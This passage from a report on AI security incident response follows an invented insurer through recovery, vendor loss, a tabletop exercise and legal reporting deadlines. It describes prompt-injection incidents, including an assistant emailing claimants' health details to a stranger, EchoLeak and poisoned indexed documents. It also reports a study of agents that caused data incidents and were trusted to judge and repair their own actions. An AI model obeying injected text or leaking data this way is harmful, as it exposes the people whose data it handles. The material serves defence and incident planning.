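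The insurer could instead rebuild without anything that arrived in the past nine days, test for an hour and have the assistant back in a little over two hours. Staff would add the recent emails after vetting them. This plan meets the RTO but misses the 24-hour RPO for most of the day, so the assistant must show handlers a warning that recent emails are missing. Three reviewers could finish the vetting in two hours. The nine-day cut-off works only if no similar document arrived before the known one, so the search should cover older sources too.

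Keeping one snapshot a week for three months would help next time, but it would also preserve text that the insurer has promised to delete. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend recording a hash of each document when it enters the index and keeping an update log that nobody can alter unnoticed. If the log also records the date and source of every passage, the insurer can remove everything that arrived after a chosen date without an old snapshot. The log wouldn't show whether a document was malicious when it arrived.

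### Returning to service

NIST advises fixing the root cause and checking restored systems before they go back into use. After Tuesday's incident, the insurer should first restore the outgoing checks and replay the malicious email in an isolated copy of the assistant. It can then let handlers ask the assistant questions with the email tool turned off. If nothing unusual appears over the next two days, it can turn the tool back on and require approval for each message.

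Someone also has to declare the recovery finished, or the temporary measures may stay in place for months. The insurer might first require five working days without a forbidden tool call, confirmation that the old credentials no longer work, and the owner's signature. CoSAI recommends a review within one or two weeks of resolving the incident, while people still remember why they made each decision.

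### Planning for the loss of a vendor

A vendor may suddenly become unavailable because it suffers a breach, has an outage, goes bankrupt, withdraws a model or suspends the customer's account by mistake. NIST recommends coordinating incident response plans with business continuity plans, which describe how work continues during a disruption. Otherwise the security team may cut off a service that the claims team cannot replace.

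The hypothetical insurer needs a second model from another company as a backup for vendor A's. Before an emergency, it should sign the contract, create a key with a low spending cap and add the new flow to its data-flow record. It should also check where the second model runs, because one failure could stop both models if both companies rent servers from the same cloud provider.

The substitute doesn't have to write like the original, but it has to do the job safely. The insurer could require it to pass these tests:

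- It gives the correct amount in at least 285 of 300 invented claims.
- Its tool calls have the format that the application expects, and the application runs no forbidden calls.
- It does no worse than the current model on the fixed set of prompt-injection attacks.
- It refuses no more than three of 300 ordinary requests, since medical details in injury claims may trigger a safety filter.

If the substitute passes only the accuracy and refusal tests, the insurer can use it to answer questions with all its tools turned off. A pass is valid only until either company changes its model, so the insurer should repeat the tests after each change and send the substitute a few invented claims every week.

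The manual fallback needs similar planning. If sorting an email by hand takes 30 seconds, 2,000 emails take almost 17 hours, or slightly more than a day's work for two people. The claims manager should know who those people are and which of their other tasks can wait. The insurer also has a copy of the classifier's weights on its training server, so it could run the classifier on one of its own servers. It should use that copy rather than vendor C's, which an intruder there might have altered.

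### Can an agent repair its own damage?

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) tests a system that lets an agent respond to incidents while it is working. Each response rule has three parts: the tool that triggers the rule, a description of the incident to check for, and the repair. One rule applies whenever an agent runs Python code. The agent checks whether it has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If so, it deletes the copy, looks for others and ends the original task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans.

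The researchers tried this with three kinds of agent, all using GPT-5. One wrote and ran code, one did household tasks in a simulation, and one used a web browser. The agents caused 757 incidents in 1,210 risky tasks. In the other tasks, they refused to take the harmful action or failed to complete it.

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Repeat prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 | 122 of the 122 that were repairable | 535 |
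| Household simulation | 143 | 143 | 134 | 138 |
| Computer use | 47 | 44 | 43 | 43 |

*AIR's results with rules written by people, added up across the categories that Xiao and colleagues report.*

The code agent's perfect repair score covers only seven of its 25 incident types. Xiao and colleagues classed the other 18 types, which accounted for 445 incidents, as irreversible. These included deleting a sensitive file and posting one online. AIR checks for an incident only after a tool has run, so it would have detected the theft of the invented insurer's claim data only after the email had been sent.

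Without the written repair instructions, the computer-use agent's repair rate fell from 97.7% to 76.6%, and the household agent's from 92.3% to 81.0%. The new blocking rules also reduced incidents on repeated tasks. In a sample of 100 code tasks, incidents fell from 54 in the first round to six in the second and none in the third. The researchers ran the same tasks each time, so this doesn't show how well the rules would work against an attacker who changes tactics.

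AIR took 7 to 12 seconds on average to detect an incident and another 11 to 26 to repair it. Its checks slowed safe tasks by 40% to 44%. It raised no false alarms in 50 safe household tasks or 35 safe browser tasks. With such small samples, the true false-alarm rates could still be about 6% and 8%, and the browser agent failed 27 of its 35 tasks for other reasons. The researchers report no false-alarm test for the code agent.

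When GPT-5 wrote the response rules itself, the detection rate ranged from 85% for the code agent to 96% for the household agent. Some of its rules required impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file. Xiao and colleagues recommend that people check such rules before use.

The larger weakness is that the agent judges its own actions. An attacker who has tricked it into sending an email might also convince it that the email was legitimate, and the study did not test the checks against attackers who tried to deceive them. One of the study's example repairs deletes a phishing email from the inbox, which would destroy evidence. The insurer could use the agent's judgement as an alarm but leave containment to ordinary code, which would save the email, suspend the mail token and alert a person.

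### A tabletop exercise: vendor C is breached

In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through a hypothetical incident without touching real systems. CoSAI recommends holding one every quarter, with a different scenario each time and people from several departments. The fictional insurer invites the analyst on duty, the incident commander, the head of claims IT, the claims manager, a lawyer and the person who manages vendor contracts. A facilitator reads the prompts aloud and records the time of each decision.

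| Time | Prompt | Decision | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Vendor C's status page reports an intruder in its systems since Sunday morning. It names no customers. | Wait for details or disconnect? | By 9:10, someone with authority orders staff to stop the mail-sorting program and block traffic to vendor C. |
| 9:15 | The engineer who manages API key C is on holiday. | Who can cancel it? | By 9:25, a second administrator explains how to save the access logs, then cancel the key and the deployment account. |
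| 9:30 | There are 150 unsorted emails. One claimant needs a hospital bill paid today. | How does work continue? | By 9:40, the claims manager names the people who will sort emails and a way to find urgent ones. |
| 9:45 | Vendor C says the intruder could read requests and replace customers' models. | What may have leaked, and which results are unreliable? | By 10:00, the team finds rows 2, 13 and 16 in the data-flow record and marks every email sorted since Sunday for checking. |
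| 10:15 | An engineer offers to run the classifier on the insurer's own server. | Which copy is safe? | By 10:25, the team chooses the copy on the training server, compares its hash with the recorded one and lists the tests to run. |
| 10:45 | Vendor C says the problem is fixed. The managing director wants to reconnect before lunch. | Reconnect? | The team refuses until it has new credentials, newly uploaded weights, passed tests and approval from the owner and the security team. |

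*Prompts, decisions and pass criteria for the invented insurer's exercise.*

In this exercise, the team blocks traffic to vendor C before cancelling credentials, because vendor C holds no credentials for the insurer's systems and each new email sent to it could add to the leak. A team that follows the general order without checking the data-flow record might lose time by cancelling credentials first.

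The 9:45 prompt is probably the hardest. Cutting off vendor C doesn't correct the decisions already made, and an attacker who replaced the classifier could have sent fraudulent claims to a queue that few people check. At 2,000 emails a day, about 6,000 need sorting again. Sorting them by hand would take 50 hours, so the team has good reason to keep a clean classifier ready.

The insurer passes only if it meets all six criteria. For each one it misses, the facilitator records an owner and a deadline, and the team repeats that part within a month. The second administrator should also create a spare key at vendor C that week, cancel it and time how long it takes to stop working, because describing how to cancel a key doesn't prove that anyone can do it.

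## Who must be told about an AI security incident, and by when?

One security incident can create several legal reporting deadlines, because each law has its own trigger. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes a US utility that may have to report the same incident to several federal agencies, each with its own definition and deadline. Most of the laws relevant to the invented insurer don't mention AI. Whether they apply depends on whose data an intruder reached and what business the company is in. A vendor's contractual duty to warn its customers is separate from these laws.

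### Duties that apply with or without AI

The GDPR covers any organisation that decides how to use personal data. NIS2 is an EU directive on the security of important services, and DORA is the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, including insurance. The US has a law on incidents at critical infrastructure (CIRCIA), a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) disclosure rule for listed companies, and a separate breach law in every state.

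| Law | Trigger | First deadline | Recipient | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Awareness of a personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours | Data protection authority; also the people affected if the risk is high | Type of breach, rough numbers of people and records, a contact, likely consequences, measures taken |
| NIS2 | Awareness of a significant incident at a covered organisation, such as a hospital or cloud provider | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for a fuller notice | National response team or authority | First, whether the cause looks malicious and other countries may be affected; then severity, impact and technical signs of the attack |
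| DORA | Classification of an incident as major | 4 hours after classification, and normally within 24 hours of awareness | Financial supervisor | What happened, when, why it counts as major, and which countries and firms it may affect |
| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Reasonable belief that a covered incident has occurred, or payment of a ransom | 72 hours; 24 for a ransom | CISA | Affected systems, dates, impact, flaws used and the attacker's methods |
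| SEC rule | A listed company's decision that an incident is material to investors | 4 business days | The public, through a filing | Nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the company |
| State breach laws | Usually, theft of listed data such as a name with a Social Security number | Often 30 to 60 days; some states set no number | The people affected; often the state attorney general | What happened, which data, and what people can do |

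*Reporting duties that do not depend on the use of AI.*

DORA and GDPR have different triggers, so an incident may start one reporting deadline but not the other. If a thief ran up a bill with the insurer's key for vendor A but didn't read any claims, that might start the DORA deadline but not the GDPR one. In the Tuesday incident, the assistant had emailed health details to a stranger. The analyst confirmed this at about 9:15, so the GDPR notice would be due by about 9:15 on Friday, even though only five people were affected.

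The SEC's four-day deadline starts when the company decides that the incident is material. The rule requires the company to decide without unreasonable delay, so that it doesn't put off the decision to gain time. Banking associations petitioned the SEC in 2025 to withdraw the disclosure requirement, so listed companies should check the current rule before relying on an older plan.

NIS2 is a directive, so each EU country has its own version, and some countries were late in adopting one. The insurer reports under DORA instead, but vendor C may have NIS2 duties. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers, including software makers, have had a separate duty to report actively exploited flaws and severe incidents affecting their products, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

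CIRCIA's duties have been delayed repeatedly. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 legal deadline to finish it. The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA. Many commenters wanted a narrower rule that fits better with existing ones. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said "a lot of attention" had gone into this, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

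The GDPR's deadline may change too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it from 72 hours to 96 and requiring notice to the authority only when the risk to people is high. A company that plans for 72 hours will meet either deadline.

### Duties for developers of high-risk and frontier AI

A second group of laws applies to companies because of the AI they develop. The EU AI Act imposes separate reporting duties on providers of high-risk systems (Article 73) and providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk (Article 55). California and New York regulate developers of frontier models, which California defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

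| Law | Trigger | First deadline | Recipient | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | The provider finds a likely link between its high-risk system and a serious incident | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | The incident and its link to the system; a first report may be incomplete |
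| AI Act, Article 55 | The provider learns of a serious incident involving its model | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The incident and possible corrective measures |
| California (in force since January 2026) | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | State Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Date, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use |
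| New York (from 1 January 2027) | A large developer determines that a safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator | Much the same as in California |

*Reporting duties for AI developers.*

The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has criticised the definition as vague. For example, data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so a provider could reasonably ask whether every leak of personal data counts.

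It is also unclear whether anyone has a duty under Article 73 yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives a start date of 2 August 2026, and Digital Policy Alert lists the duty as applicable from that day to AI in certain regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, did not change Article 73's start date. But the postponed rules include the section that determines which systems are high-risk.

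Under the amendment, the Act will apply to high-risk systems on the market before those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Every high-risk system now in use is already on the market, which suggests that Article 73 has little practical effect until December 2027. A provider that reads the law this way should still record serious incidents, in case an authority disagrees. Providers can prepare by using the draft guidance and reporting template that the European Commission published in September 2025.

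The duty falls on the provider, as Latham & Watkins point out. A deployer would mainly have to tell the provider and the authority, and that duty is among those postponed to 2027 and 2028. If the invented insurer became a provider by pricing health policies with AI, *Article 73* might require it to report only breaches of fundamental-rights duties. Paragraph 9 exempts providers from most of the duty if another EU law already imposes equivalent reporting requirements, and DORA may be such a law.

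Providers of general-purpose models are already reporting incidents under the EU AI Act. The Act says only that they must report "without undue delay", but a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists them: two days for disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Under the code, providers then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

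OpenAI told the EU AI Office about its models' intrusion at Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards.

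California's definition covers the theft of a frontier model's weights only if it results in death or injury, whereas the EU's code gives a provider five days to report the theft itself.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration opposes. The order did not overturn California's or New York's law, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling, so it does not permit developers to stop reporting.

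### Vendor C reports a breach on a Friday evening

Suppose the invented insurer is in the EU. At 18:00 on a Friday, vendor C emails to say that an intruder has been reading customers' requests, including the insurer's, since Wednesday evening. The insurer handles 2,000 claims emails a day, so up to 4,000 may be affected.

The GDPR notification period starts at 18:00. Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, a company counts as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has compromised personal data, which normally means as soon as its vendor says so. Leaving the message unread until Monday would probably not delay the start, because companies are supposed to have a way of receiving such warnings. If vendor C had written only that it was investigating suspicious activity, the insurer would have had a short time to find out whether its data was involved before the period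 started. The insurer should record when it became certain and why.

Under DORA's separate test, an incident is major if it affects critical services and either involves malicious access that may lead to data loss or has at least two other effects above set thresholds. These thresholds include 10% of the clients who use the service and €100,000 in costs. Claims handling is probably a critical service, and the intruder could read claims, so the incident commander classifies the incident as major at 22:00.

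| Clock | Start | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| DORA, first notification | Classification, Friday 22:00 | Saturday 02:00, or Monday noon under the weekend rule |
| GDPR, notice to the authority | Awareness, Friday 18:00 | Monday 18:00 |
| DORA, intermediate report | First notification, here Saturday 11:00 | Tuesday 11:00 |
| DORA, final report | Intermediate report | One month later |
| GDPR, notice to claimants | Finding that the risk to them is high | Without undue delay |
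| NIS2 | Vendor C's own awareness, if the law covers it | 24 and 72 hours later, for vendor C |
| AI Act | None; sorting emails is probably not a high-risk use | None |

*The clocks after vendor C's warning to the invented insurer.*

DORA's weekend rule lets most insurers file the first notification by noon on the next working day, although supervisors can exclude the most important ones. Filing on Saturday has the small disadvantage of an earlier deadline for the intermediate report, which is due 72 hours after the first notification. If the insurer waited until Monday noon, it would have until Thursday noon to send the intermediate report, but the supervisor would hear nothing all weekend about an attack that might affect other insurers.

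The GDPR has no such weekend rule. An EU regulation of 1971 requires periods of two days or more to include at least two working days, which might move the deadline to Tuesday. An authority might not accept that argument for a deadline set in hours, so the insurer should plan for a Monday evening deadline.

By Saturday morning the insurer still doesn't know how many people the emails concern, whether the intruder kept copies or whether anyone replaced the classifier. It also doesn't know whether vendor C's subcontractors are involved, since row 16 of its data-flow record is mostly blank. Neither law requires it to wait for these answers. The GDPR allows a company to provide information in stages, and the first notice could read:

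> At 18:00 on Friday our email-sorting vendor told us that an intruder had been reading requests from our account since Wednesday evening. The requests contained claimants' emails, some with health details. Up to 4,000 emails may be affected. We do not yet know how many people they concern or whether the intruder kept copies. We disconnected the vendor at 18:40 and cancelled our keys. We are checking how the affected emails were sorted and will send an update by Wednesday.

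The notice should also give a contact and describe the likely consequences, such as fraud that uses details of real claims. The insurer should not write that there is "no evidence of misuse" without saying what it checked. Fireworks gave a similar assurance about customers' datasets in its first bulletin and had to correct it in the second.

Because some emails contain health details, the insurer will probably have to tell the claimants as well. It can start with those whose emails it has already identified. One person should keep a single timeline for all the reports, so that the supervisor and the data protection authority don't receive different accounts.

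### Sharing information voluntarily

Legally required reports go to authorities, which may not warn other companies quickly. After removing claimants' details, the insurer could also tell those companies how an attack was worded, which address it came from and how it got past the insurer's checks.

MITRE launched AI Incident Sharing in October 2024. Companies submit incidents in confidence, and MITRE shares anonymised versions with other participants. MITRE can also use the incidents to add attack techniques to its ATLAS catalogue. Anonymity makes companies more willing to contribute, but it may remove details that defenders need, such as which product was involved.

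In the US, CISA also accepts voluntary reports. Its form, updated in November 2026, covers malware, social engineering, hacking and insiders. Mascellino reports that a federal programme can protect the information from disclosure. Companies are less sure about the protections that a separate law gives those who share information about threats. Geller (2026) reports in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that infrastructure associations want Congress to renew that law for ten years. Before relying on its protections, a company should confirm that they are in force.

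CISA's voluntary *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025, lists what a company should send about an AI incident or flaw and explains how the agency passes it on. Its checklists are still useful, but its procedures may be out of date. *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) reported in September that the agency was setting up a new structure for working with industry, and it is unclear how the playbook fits into it.

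### Should prompt-injection flaws get CVE numbers?

CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that gives each known software flaw a number. MITRE runs it with US government funding, and approved organisations, including many software companies, assign the numbers. Security teams use the numbers to check whether two warnings concern the same flaw and whether they have installed the fix.

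Prompt injection fits this system badly because a typical entry names a product and its affected versions, while prompt injection is a weakness of language models in general. If each successful wording received its own number, the catalogue would fill up with entries that nobody could close.

However, customers need a way to refer to flaws in hosted services. EchoLeak has a number, CVE-2025-32711, although customers had nothing to install. They could still learn from the number that a flaw had existed, and ask Microsoft about the period before the fix. If a flaw has no number, the vendor can repair it quietly and customers may never learn that they were at risk.

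A reasonable rule is to assign a vulnerability number to a fault in a particular product that lets injected text cause harm, but not to a model's general tendency to follow such text. EchoLeak qualifies because it depended on specific faults in Copilot's safeguards. The self-copying attack on Copilot for Word is harder to classify because, although it was specific to one product, no available fix covered the whole class of attack.

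The invented insurer wouldn't need a number for the update that turned off its email checks, because nobody else uses its application. If the cause were a fault in a library that other companies use, the insurer should report it privately to the maintainers, who can request a number and prepare a fix before attackers learn the details.
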